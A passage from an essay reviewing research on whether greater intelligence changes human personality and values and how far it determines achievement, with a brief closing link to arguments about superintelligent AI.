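Most of these traits describe temperament and don't show what people use their abilities for. Personality research comes closest to measuring bad values when it studies "dark traits": narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse), Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends) and, in some lists, sadism. If intelligence made people good, these traits should be rarer among more intelligent people.

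More intelligent people don't seem to have different personalities and values. Stanek and Ones estimate that general mental ability correlates at .03 with narcissism and .01 with Machiavellianism, and Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of .02 for honesty–humility. In *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits*, a review centred on his own team's work, Stankov (2018) also says there is no evidence that the dark traits correlate with ability.

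Results for particular abilities are less consistent. Stanek and Ones report that scores on tests of induction, which ask people to find the rule behind a pattern, correlate .10 with Machiavellianism (72,153 people) but also .06 with being non-manipulative (123,436 people). Both correlations are tiny, but they should have opposite signs, because Machiavellian people are manipulative almost by definition. The most likely reason they don't is that different questionnaires, given to different people, measure somewhat different things under similar names.

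Stankov and a colleague also analysed 19 measures of social attitudes and found three main factors. One, which they call "nastiness", is acceptance of violence and of dubious means to selfish ends. People who did better on a number-series test scored slightly lower on it (a correlation of −.17). Another factor, morality, is appreciation of principles that help people live together and act unselfishly. It had virtually no correlation with test scores (−.01). Stankov doesn't treat correlations weaker than .20 as noteworthy.

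### Religion and politics

Religiosity has one of the stronger links to intelligence. Stankov describes a meta-analysis by Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall, which covered 63 studies and found a correlation of −.20 to −.25 between intelligence and strength of religious belief. Stankov's own figure, again with number series, was −.20. At these correlations, someone with an IQ of 130 would be expected to fall between the 31st and 34th percentiles for religious belief, and roughly three in ten such people would still be more religious than average.

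Evidence on political attitudes is similar. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between intelligence and "openness to values", which in practice means liberal and unconventional views. The correlation was stronger for acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary (.22), than for reasoning about unfamiliar problems (.15). Knowledge depends more on schooling, so part of this link may come from education.

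Education could account for part of the link with religion too. More educated people do better on intelligence tests, and university may also loosen people's ties to the religion they grew up with. Suppose, with made-up figures, that intelligence correlates −.22 with religiosity and .50 with years of education, and that education correlates −.20 with religiosity. Among people with the same amount of education, the correlation between intelligence and religiosity would be

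$\dfrac{-0.22 - (0.50 \times -0.20)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.20^2)}} \approx -0.14$

So about a third of the link would disappear. But if intelligence leads people to stay in education longer, holding education constant also removes part of intelligence's effect. The true effect could be stronger or weaker than −.14. Social class raises the same difficulty, since richer parents can pass on both better schooling and particular beliefs.

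Differences between countries may also explain some of Stankov's number-series results, which come from a cross-cultural study. People in poorer countries may be both more religious and less used to such tests. Of his three factors, only morality had no link with test scores, and it also hardly varies between countries. We would expect this pattern if national differences partly explained the other two factors' links with test scores.

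Even if intelligence makes people less religious, it may not change their final goals. Someone who stops believing that prayer works may still want what they used to pray for. Which views count as unconventional also depends on where someone lives. A bright student who rejects the orthodoxy of a conservative village might have rejected liberal orthodoxy if they had grown up in a liberal city, and a questionnaire based on the village's conventions would record these as opposite values.

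### Cooperation

Greater intelligence can change what people do even when their values stay the same, so behavior may not be a better guide to values than a questionnaire. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players might earn 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. After every round there is a probability $p$ of another. Your partner will cooperate until you betray them and never again after that.

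If $p$ is the chance of another round, you can expect to earn $3/(1-p)$ points in total by always cooperating and $5 + p/(1-p)$ by always betraying your partner. When the chance is 75%, cooperation earns 12 points and betrayal 8. When it is 25%, cooperation earns 4 and betrayal about 5.3. A completely selfish player who works this out will cooperate in the first game and betray in the second, while one who thinks only about the present round will betray in both.

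If intelligent people cooperated more in long games, they might simply be better at foreseeing the consequences of betrayal. An experimenter would need to include short games, where betrayal benefits the player, to distinguish foresight from kindness. If intelligent people did not cooperate more in the short games, their extra cooperation in the long ones was probably strategic. Stankov notes that economists typically use such games to study generosity and reciprocity, and he recommends designing some that test reasoning and personality together. In questionnaire data, Stanek and Ones found a correlation of .00 between general mental ability and the trait of cooperation, which gives no sign that intelligent people are more cooperative by temperament.

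### How far these results can stretch

Almost all of this evidence compares people's test scores with their descriptions of themselves. Colom and Shih Ma discuss an earlier study that looked for one broad factor behind personality and mental illness. Scores on tests of mental performance were unrelated to this factor, but answers to a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses were related to it. The difference in method could therefore be hiding part of a link between intelligence and character. The link could also be weaker than it looks, if intelligent people are better at spotting which answer makes them look good. People also judge themselves against those around them, so a physicist surrounded by other physicists may not feel especially curious.

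Many samples, such as those made up of university students, also vary less in intelligence than the general population, which shrinks any correlation with it. If the spread of intelligence in a sample is 60% of the normal spread, a true correlation of .20 will show up as about .12. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains that researchers can correct for this when they know how the sample was selected. Neither of the two large meta-analyses did so, and Anglim and colleagues say the necessary information is rarely available. The correlations in both meta-analyses may therefore be slightly low for the whole population.

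None of these corrections would justify applying the results to minds far outside the range of the people tested. Children grow about six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten. If they continued at that rate, they would be more than three metres tall at forty. Likewise, the formula for openness predicts that a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be four standard deviations above average in openness. No person has come close to that level of intelligence, so there is no data to check the prediction against.

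The correlations also come from a single species. People have similar brains, grow up in families, go through school and grow old, and some of these things affect both test scores and character. For example, if intelligence and calm are correlated in older people because ageing affects both, minds that don't age wouldn't show that correlation.

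## Does personality change when a person's intelligence changes?

Comparing more and less intelligent people cannot settle whether greater intelligence inevitably changes personality, because that claim is about one mind before and after a change. Two things can be correlated across people even if changing one has no effect on the other. People with bigger houses tend to own bigger cars, for example, but adding a bedroom has no effect on the size of the owner's car. A real effect can also leave no correlation. If rising intelligence made half of all people bolder and the other half more cautious, intelligence and boldness might be uncorrelated even though everyone had changed.

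### The ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would take several thousand adults, choose half of them at random and permanently raise their general intelligence by, say, 30 IQ points. The other half would get a dummy treatment with the same effects except the rise in intelligence, and nobody would know who had received which. Friends would rate everyone's personality beforehand and for years afterwards. To learn about people's values, the researchers would also watch what they did when acting on those values required a sacrifice.

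The dummy treatment is there to cancel out the method's side effects. If a method changes someone's intelligence by $\Delta I$, the change in a trait $T$ is roughly

$\Delta T = b\,\Delta I + m$

where $b$ is how much the trait changes for each unit of intelligence, and $m$ is whatever the method does to the trait by other routes. A study of a single method shows only the total. Across several methods, though, a large $b$ should usually move the trait one way when intelligence rises and the other way when it falls.

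Nobody has a treatment like this, and even studies of modest gains tend to be too small. In *Non-verbal IQ Gains from Relational Operant Training Explain Variance in Educational Attainment*, McLoughlin, Tyndall and colleagues (2020) write that most earlier studies of their method, which trains children to reason about how things relate to one another, were too small. Their own study had only 49 children. Lowering people's intelligence on purpose would be unethical, so evidence about losses has to come from poisoning and disease.

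### Extra schooling

Keeping children in school is one of the best-documented ways to raise their test scores. A meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) drew on 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The gain depended on the comparison, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports:

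| Comparison | Gain from one extra year |
|---|---|
| Children whose birthdays fall just before or just after the cut-off for starting school | 5.23 IQ points |
| Pupils who had to stay in basic education for an extra year, and pupils who didn't | 2.06 |
| People who took an extra year of higher education, and people with similar earlier scores who didn't | 1.20 |

The birthday comparison is convincing because the children are almost the same age and chance largely decides which of them start school a year earlier. The figure for higher education is less reliable. Tests contain error, so some people are more intelligent than their early score suggests, and those people may be more likely to stay in education. They would score higher on a later test even if university had no effect on their intelligence.

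Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, which created a natural experiment. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of over 100,000 men there that estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of schooling.

Some of these gains may not be in general intelligence. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that schools mainly teach knowledge and particular skills. But *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that, among 6,567 children aged nine to eleven, schooling also raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

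All these figures are for test scores. Researchers could also give a personality questionnaire to children on either side of the birthday cut-off. Between people, openness is about 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of intelligence. If openness rose at the same rate when a child's intelligence increased, a gain of five IQ points, or a third of a standard deviation, would raise it by only 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 7,000 children. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because school also teaches children to sit still, obey unfamiliar adults and get along with classmates.

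### Mental exercise

In 2012, Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported that cognitive training had made older adults more open to experience. Participants practised inductive reasoning for 16 weeks and also did crosswords and Sudoku, while the control group stayed on a waiting list. Elizabeth Stine-Morrow, who led the research, suggested in a report on ScienceBlog that growing confidence in their reasoning may have helped participants enjoy intellectual challenges, though the team hadn't tested this. If she is right, a course that raised people's confidence without improving their reasoning might have worked just as well. A new hobby might also have been enough, since people who have just spent months on puzzles are likely to say on a questionnaire that they enjoy them.

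*Long-term effects of an extensive cognitive training on personality development* (Sander, Schmiedek and colleagues, 2017) looked for a lasting effect by comparing 204 people who had done about 100 daily sessions of memory and speed exercises with 86 who had done none. Half of the trained group were in their twenties or just over 30, and the rest were between 65 and 80. The younger people also improved on reasoning tests they hadn't practised, but the older ones didn't.

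Two years later, the training had made no difference to openness in either age group. It had affected only conscientiousness, which rose less in the trained group than in the control group. Sander and colleagues hadn't expected this and want the result replicated before anyone draws conclusions.

The two experiments may not conflict. Jackson's team measured openness during the training and for some weeks afterwards, so a rise could have faded within two years. Their exercises also got harder as people improved, while Sander's participants stayed at the difficulty level set at the start.

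Sander's study was also too small to detect a modest effect. Only 167 trained and 71 untrained people answered the second questionnaire. If people's openness scores two years apart correlate at about 0.7, the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected was about 0.3 standard deviations. If openness rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence, a difference that large would require a gain of more than 20 IQ points. So the result counts against a strong effect of intelligence on openness, but it is what we'd expect if the effect were weak.

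### Finnish conscripts

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade during the twentieth century, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect. If intelligence shapes character, we might expect average personality to have changed too.

From 1982 to 2000, Finland's army gave conscripts the same two-hour test, which measured intelligence with reasoning problems and personality with 218 yes-or-no statements about themselves. In *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits* (2017), Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues analysed the results of 419,523 men born between 1962 and 1976, or 79% of all Finnish men born in those years. They also calculated how much of the rise in each score they would have predicted from changes in family background alone, such as better-educated parents and fewer siblings.

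| Measure | Rise from the 1962 to the 1976 cohort, in standard deviations | Share predicted from background |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 0.65 | 25% |
| Sociability | 0.58 | 26% |
| Leadership motivation | 0.55 | 34% |
| Activity and energy | 0.47 | 20% |
| Achievement striving | 0.38 | 44% |
| Dutifulness | 0.27 | 41% |
| Deliberation | 0.26 | 14% |
| Visuospatial reasoning | 0.55 | 45% |
| Arithmetic | 0.40 | 65% |
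| Verbal reasoning | 0.21 | 119% |

An eighth trait, interest in traditionally masculine work and hobbies, hardly changed. The 119% means that improvements in people's backgrounds predicted a larger rise in verbal scores than actually occurred.

Intelligence and personality scores rose together, but greater intelligence probably didn't cause most of the change in personality. Personality scores rose by similar amounts among men at every level of cognitive ability. If higher ability were the cause, men with the same ability should have had similar personality scores regardless of when they were born.

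The change in personality also looks too large for the rise in ability to explain. Jokela and colleagues combined the ability scores into one measure and the personality scores into another, weighting them by how well they predicted earnings. They found that ability had risen by 0.44 standard deviations and personality by 0.57. Within the sample, ability and personality correlated at 0.41, much higher than the correlations between intelligence and the Big Five traits, perhaps because the personality test includes questions about how able the men feel. Even if the whole correlation came from intelligence shaping personality, the rise in ability would account for only 0.41 × 0.44 = 0.18 standard deviations, about a third of the change in personality.

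Family background predicted 64% of the combined rise in ability but only 33% of the rise in personality scores, so the two trends seem to have partly different causes. Jokela and colleagues don't know what those causes are. They used a set of statements designed to detect flattering answers, and found that an increase in such answers among later conscripts couldn't explain the personality trend.

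Higher test scores may also not reflect higher general intelligence (g). *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, possibly because people's abilities had become more specialised. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites Norwegian research that suggests something similar. If the Finnish gains were of this kind, we can learn little from them about how greater general intelligence affects character.

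Finnish intelligence test scores levelled off among men born in the late 1970s. If intelligence had been driving the change in personality, personality scores should have levelled off too. They showed no clear trend in those years, but the army had just moved the personality test to local draft boards, so the later results aren't properly comparable with the earlier ones. The data also leave out women, and the personality test doesn't seem to measure openness or agreeableness.

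### Lead poisoning

Lead damages children's brains and lowers their IQ. In most places poorer children are exposed to more of it, so researchers struggle to separate its effects from those of poverty. But in Dunedin, New Zealand, rich and poor children had similar amounts of lead in their blood.

*Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* (Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) used blood samples taken from 579 Dunedin children at age eleven. People who knew them well rated their personalities at ages 26, 32 and 38. For each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in childhood, they were rated 0.14 standard deviations less conscientious, 0.09 less agreeable and 0.10 more neurotic as adults. They were also rated slightly less open, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

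Lower intelligence probably doesn't explain the fall in conscientiousness, since the two are almost uncorrelated in the general population. Lead could have caused it more directly. According to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, lead also makes adolescents more impulsive, hyperactive and aggressive, and people exposed to more of it differ in the size of brain areas involved in mood and decision-making. The same paper describes a study in which the link between lead and crime was no longer significant after adjusting for whether people had finished school. So lower ability may cause some of the harm by making people struggle at school. Reuben and colleagues adjusted for the mothers' IQs but not for the children's own, so their results can't show how much of the change in personality came through intelligence.

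A much larger study, *The impact of childhood lead exposure on adult personality* (Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues, 2021), covered over 1.5 million people in the United States and Europe. It used the phasing-out of leaded petrol to compare Americans born before and after lead in the air peaked in their county. Those born after the peak were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. In The Conversation article *Lead exposure during childhood may influence adult personality*, the team described the effect of lead as relatively small.

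But people born in different years also grew up with different schools, technology and family sizes. *What Are the Effects of Early-Childhood Exposure to Environmental Lead on Personality?* (Fraas, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the American data, allowing each birth year its own average personality, so that the estimate relied on comparing people born in the same year across counties. The effects of the phase-out largely disappeared.

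Fraas and colleagues still accept that removing lead raised children's IQs. If both conclusions are right, American children became somewhat more intelligent without any detectable change in their average personality. That would be good evidence that small gains in intelligence don't strongly affect personality, although the team didn't measure the IQs of the people who took the personality test.

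An earlier paper by the same group makes intelligence an even less likely explanation. In *Effects of Early Childhood Exposure to Ambient Lead and Particulate Matter*, Fraas, Lutter and colleagues (2023) studied 130,000 adults and found that early exposure to lead made people less agreeable but more open. Lead lowers intelligence, and more intelligent people are usually more open, so we would have expected openness to fall.

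### Old age and dementia

Alzheimer's disease can cause a far larger loss of ability than lead does. People with the disease are typically less open than healthy people of their age, according to *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of the research. Some of that difference probably existed before they became ill. In one long-term study in the review, more open people had a 14% lower risk of developing Alzheimer's.

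Openness may help preserve intelligence if curious people keep giving their minds more to do. Nishita, Tange and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Positive Effects of Openness on Cognitive Aging in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* by measuring openness in 2,214 Japanese adults and then following their abilities for about 13 years. They reported that openness had positive effects on cognitive aging. Openness and ability could therefore be correlated in old age even if losing intelligence had no effect on personality.

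A better test is whether the people whose ability changes most also change most in personality. Leib and Miller (2018), in *Shared and Unique Properties of Openness and Intellect*, tested this in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and found that changes in openness did not predict changes in cognition. This was a conference poster about one trait, but its design addresses the question more directly than most.

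Dementia also damages the parts of the brain that control emotion and behaviour, so a change of character doesn't have to come from a loss of intelligence. In frontotemporal dementia, people often lose tact and self-control while their memory is still fairly good.

### Genes that affect both

A genetic correlation measures how much the gene variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. Openness seems to have the clearest genetic correlation with intelligence, a positive one. Neuroticism has a slight negative correlation, and conscientiousness and agreeableness seem to have little. These estimates are rough, because common variants account for only about a tenth of the variation in traits such as neuroticism.

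A genetic variant linked to both intelligence and personality might affect each through a separate process in the brain. It might raise intelligence, which then changes personality. Or children might inherit it from well-educated parents who also fill the house with books. Intelligence itself would change personality only in the second case.

Researchers sometimes use genes to study cause and effect, because children inherit their parents' variants at random. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses this method and concludes that intelligence and schooling each increase the other. Using it to test whether intelligence changes personality would require assuming that the variants affect personality only through intelligence. That assumption sets $m$ to zero in the equation above, which we can't take for granted. Statistical checks can catch some violations of the assumption, but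 not all.

Genetic overlap does matter to anyone who wants to select embryos for intelligence, because the choice would also shift other traits. If selection raises average intelligence by $\Delta I$, the expected change in another trait is

$\Delta T = r_g\,\dfrac{h_T}{h_I}\,\Delta I$

Here $r_g$ is the genetic correlation and $h^2$ is heritability, the share of a trait's variation associated with genetic differences. Suppose, with made-up figures, that intelligence and openness have a genetic correlation of 0.3 and heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Selection that raised average IQ by 15 points, or one standard deviation, would then raise average openness by about 0.27 standard deviations.

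Parents who selected directly for openness would be choosing whatever raises scores on a questionnaire, which could include things they didn't intend, such as liberal opinions, a love of art or a high opinion of oneself. Intelligence is a safer target in this respect, because very different tests all reflect the same general factor, g.

A genetic correlation of 0.3 means that intelligence and openness share only 9% of their genetic variation. With good enough data, parents could in principle choose embryos with variants that raise intelligence without changing expected openness. But this selection determines which embryo becomes a person, so it doesn't change the intelligence or character of an existing person.

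### From small changes to large ones

Changes of a few IQ points don't seem to have a strong or consistent effect on personality. Openness, the trait most closely linked to intelligence, rose after reasoning training, stayed the same after a longer course of memory exercises, and was higher in people exposed to lead, which lowers IQ. A weak effect could still exist, because training and lead exposure have other effects that could easily hide it.

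These results are also averages, so greater intelligence could still inevitably change personality, but in different directions for different people. If a gain in intelligence made half of people 0.3 standard deviations more agreeable and the other half 0.3 less, the average wouldn't change. The standard deviation would increase by only about 4%, which most studies would miss. To test this, researchers would have to follow each person closely enough to distinguish real changes from questionnaire error.

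We know even less about values. The Finnish test included a question about whether a man would return the money if a shop gave him too much change, and this is about as close as any of these studies came to measuring values. Nobody measured whether people's final goals had changed.

None of the studies tests a large rise in intelligence. The biggest average gains, from a year of school or between the first and last Finnish cohorts, were roughly five to seven IQ points, and we can't assume that a gain of 50 points would simply have ten times the effect. Someone who starts to find all their old conversations boring may give up the job, friends and religion that they might have kept if their reasoning had improved only slightly.

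Growing up is the only large rise in intelligence that people ordinarily go through. IQ scores don't show it because they compare children with others of the same age, but a fifteen-year-old reasons far better than a five-year-old and usually wants very different things. It is hard to tell how much of that change in wants comes from intelligence, because the fifteen-year-old has also had ten more years of experience and gone through puberty, which changes what people want regardless of any effect on intelligence.

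## How far does intelligence decide what a person achieves?

A fifteen-year-old also gets far more of what they want than a five-year-old does, partly because they reason better and partly because they are stronger, can travel alone and may have some money. Effectiveness, or how well an agent achieves its goals, depends on all of these things. In arguments about very capable AI, people often infer greater power directly from greater intelligence, so it matters how closely the two are related in humans.

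Intelligence and achievement go together fairly closely at school. Stankov and Lee (2025), in *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, cite a review in which the two correlated at .54 on average, with individual results between .30 and .70. They also cite lower averages of .34 and .25. The correlations for work are lower still, and psychologists disagree sharply about them.

### The dispute over job performance

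For more than twenty years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Hunter had worked it out from hundreds of studies in which the US Employment Service gave workers the General Aptitude Test Battery and asked supervisors to rate them. The estimate is an adjusted figure, well above the average correlation found in those studies. In jobs of medium complexity, scores and ratings correlated at .28.

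Hunter corrected this figure twice. Supervisors' ratings contain error, and he assumed a reliability of .60, so he divided .28 by the square root of .60 and got .36. He then allowed for range restriction, which means that people who hold a job differ less in ability than the people who might have applied for it. If $U$ is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among workers, the standard correction is

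$r_{\text{corrected}} = \dfrac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$

Hunter's $U$ was 1.5, which raised the estimate from .36 to about .51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reject the second correction, which they admit having used and taught. The employers had hired people using interviews or other methods, not this test, so hiring would narrow the range of test scores only to the extent that those methods correlated with the test. A $U$ of 1.5 would require a correlation of at least .80, but the highest the researchers could find for any common hiring method was about .50. Without the correction, and with two European meta-analyses added, their estimate is .31.

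Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the test's manual gives the spread of scores in every sample, so nobody has to guess how narrow the range was. Hunter used those figures. Employers narrow the range when they hire, and also when they dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones.

Hunter did compare each group of workers with the whole workforce, which varies more than the applicants for any one job. But Ones and Viswesvaran point to earlier research, some of it by Sackett, in which applicants' scores varied only about 10% less than the general population's. Reducing $U$ by 10%, to 1.35, turns Hunter's .36 into about .46. If we start from .32, the figure Sackett and colleagues give for the same studies across jobs of every complexity, the result is about .41. So for these old data, .31 looks somewhat low and .51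 somewhat high.

Newer data show a weaker correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of .16, or .22 after correction. Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen an early version, suspected that recent studies are unrepresentative. Once nearly everyone accepted that ability predicts performance, researchers may have been more likely to publish exceptions or studies promoting a new test.

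Education may also explain the drop. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, compared four waves of data and found that ability had gone from explaining as much as 42.3% of the variance in performance to explaining 2.6%. They attribute this to employers asking for degrees, which has made applicants for the same job more alike in ability. If they are right, intelligence may matter as much as it ever did, but have more of its effect earlier, when it helps decide who gets the degree.

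### What a worker can do and what a worker does

All these estimates rely mainly on supervisors' opinions. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that supervisors are poor judges of skill and that ability predicts objective measures much better than it predicts their ratings. In one dataset they reanalysed, intelligence correlated at .49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but only .27 with supervisors' ratings. They also mention a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated at .27 with accuracy with a handgun at a stationary target. They think it absurd that reasoning should predict marksmanship better than job performance.

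However, a hands-on test shows what someone can do for an afternoon with an examiner watching. According to Cucina and Hayes, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise roughly this objection in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Cucina and Hayes doubt that it matters, but it seems to matter here. A supervisor's rating may be biased, but it reflects a whole year, including the days when a skilled worker turned up late or made little effort. Some of the gap between .49 and .27 could therefore come from people not always using the abilities they have. The data don't show how much, because favouritism would also lower the correlation with ratings.

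The dispute continues. Cucina, Hayes, Ones and Viswesvaran all helped write *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### How often does the higher scorer do better?

Suppose test scores and performance are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how they go together. Pick two people at random. Let $X$ be the difference between their scores and $Y$ the difference in their performance, both in standard units. We can write

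$Y = rX + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z$

where $Z$ stands for everything unrelated to the score. On a graph of $X$ against $Z$, every direction from the centre is equally likely. $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs only in two wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos r$. So the higher scorer performs better with probability

$1 - \dfrac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$

| Estimate of $r$ | Variance explained | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
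|---|---|---|
| .22 (studies from this century) | 5% | 57% |
| .31 (Sackett and colleagues) | 10% | 60% |
| .51 (Schmidt and Hunter) | 26% | 67% |

Even at the highest estimate, the lower scorer performs better in a third of pairs. But a weak predictor is more useful when choosing among many people. The best scorer out of ten applicants is about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so an employer who always hired that person could expect performance at about the 68th percentile of applicants if $r$ is .31, and the 78th if it is .51.

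### Top earners and chief executives

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory army test. Men with higher wages had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. If intelligence largely decided success, the top earners should have been extremely intelligent. The researchers, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2023), said that luck probably plays a major role at the top, along with the social environment people were born into.

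Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau among the Finnish conscripts whose personality scores had risen between the 1962 and 1976 cohorts, but didn't find it. Average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale, even though the Finnish records blur the highest wages, which should have hidden some of the rise. He couldn't explain why the countries differed. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, later added data from Norway.

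The Swedish and Finnish results agree more closely on how able the top earners are. In Finland, the top 1% of earners had an average ability score at the 80th percentile of all the men tested, so roughly one man in five scored above that average. For men at the 90th percentile of earnings, the average score was at the 68th percentile. Scores on the army's personality test followed almost the same curve as the ability scores, so the men who earned most also tended to be more confident, energetic and ambitious.

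*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studied nearly all the male chief executives in Sweden, using measurements of their cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at age 18. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three measures combined. Non-cognitive ability set chief executives apart from other highly skilled professionals more than cognitive ability did.

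A 2014 draft of *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* puts the same executives in the top 0.2% for pay, so about 25 times as many people match them on traits as on pay. According to a later draft, more than a hundred other managers outscored the median large-company chief executive. Some of them may never have wanted the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the most able people may decide the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty.

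In *Competent Elites*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says he had expected chief executives and investors to be nothing special, but found those he met visibly brighter and more alive than most people. This can still fit the Swedish data, since someone in the top 5% would strike most people as impressive. But he met them at small gatherings, where the hosts had presumably invited the most interesting ones. Success also makes people look confident, and he couldn't compare them with the hundred managers who outscored them and weren't invited.

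### Does more ability ever stop helping?

In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris examined long-term studies of tens of thousands of Americans and Britons and found no level beyond which higher ability test scores stopped being associated with better outcomes. A popular theory holds that intelligence matters only up to a threshold, usually an IQ of about 120, and that character and luck decide the rest. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists the threshold among five persistent beliefs about ability tests.

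Few people in such studies have extremely high scores, but the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows Americans who did exceptionally well on the SAT before they were thirteen. Even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just qualified. Ability may not fully explain this, because a twelve-year-old who scores that well may also love mathematics or have parents who teach it. Terviö cites research that found a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7% of the men with the highest score in visuospatial reasoning became inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median.

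A simple model shows how more ability can always help even though the most successful people aren't the most able. Suppose achievement is the product of several independent factors, such as ability, effort, health, opportunity and luck, and each varies equally on a logarithmic scale. With $n$ factors, ability correlates with the logarithm of achievement at $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is .50 for four factors and .32 for ten, close to the two rival estimates for job performance. With four factors, the most successful person in every thousand has an average IQ of about 125. Extra ability helps at every level in this model, but people with an IQ of 125 are far more common than people with an IQ of 160, so most of those who are also very lucky and hardworking come from the larger group.

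### Persistence, interests and opportunity

In practice, the factors affect one another, and some matter more than others. The effect of persistence is easiest to see at school. Stankov and Lee report that conscientiousness correlates at .23 with school grades but only .11 with scores on science and mathematics tests. Conscientious people are no more intelligent than others on average, so we'd expect this gap if conscientiousness mainly helps pupils hand in their homework.

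Students' belief that they can do a particular task has a stronger correlation with mathematics results, between .30 and .45. But students who are good at mathematics have good reason to believe they can do it, so the belief could be a result of achievement as much as a cause.

People tend to perform better in jobs that match their interests. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* gives a correlation of .24 between this match and performance, not far below the revised .31 for ability. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, predict performance better than either. They may partly measure ability too, since candidates have to think while they answer.

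The correlation between family background and school achievement ranges from .22 to .40, depending on the study and on how researchers measure background. Stankov and Lee describe German research which found that a well-off home helps pupils about equally at every level of intelligence. Yudkowsky calls intelligence the most unfair of the cards people are dealt. A commenter on his essay objected that a fairly dim person born rich in the United States does better than a clever one born poor in the Congo. Someone replied that the commenter had to change more than one other card to balance the intelligence card.

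Another commenter there thought that giving up one IQ point for ten million dollars would be painful but worth it, because the money would pay for a lifetime of study without a job. Money can partly substitute for intelligence, and so can health. Someone who becomes too ill to work more than two hours a day loses most of their output, even if their test scores stay the same.

Comparisons of intelligence and personality as causes of achievement depend heavily on whom researchers study. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* warns that persistence can look more important than ability among university students, who vary less in intelligence than people in general, while ability looks far more important in the whole population. Economists and psychologists still argue about the ranking. In *Comment on "The claim that personality is more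 important than intelligence"*, Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries complain that a reanalysis of their work focused on one finding and missed the main message.

### Dysrationalia

Some intelligent people have health, money and opportunity and still make bad decisions. Stanovich calls this dysrationalia. He says that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when someone gives them a clear problem and tells them to try hard. In daily life, people rarely get a clear problem or that instruction. They have to notice that there is a problem, resist the first answer that comes to mind and be willing to find out that they are wrong.

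In one of his experiments with Richard West, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other cars. They were more willing to ban a German car from American roads than to say that Germany should ban an American one. Students with high test scores showed this bias about as much as the others. They could presumably have seen that the two cases were alike, but each student read about only one, and nothing prompted them to imagine the other.

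Dysrationalia is a matter of degree. Better reasoners avoid many errors, particularly when they know the relevant rule of logic or probability and are prompted to use it. Intelligence seems to do least to prevent biases that protect a person's own side. Yudkowsky's parents, as he describes them, would be an example, because they had a side to defend when they quarreled with him about religion.

### From test scores to AI

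AI theorists often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which is close to what psychologists call success in this research. By that definition, an agent that passed every test but accomplished nothing wouldn't be intelligent. So although intelligence test scores explain only 10% of the differences in supervisors' ratings of people's work, we can't conclude that a superintelligent machine wouldn't be especially powerful.

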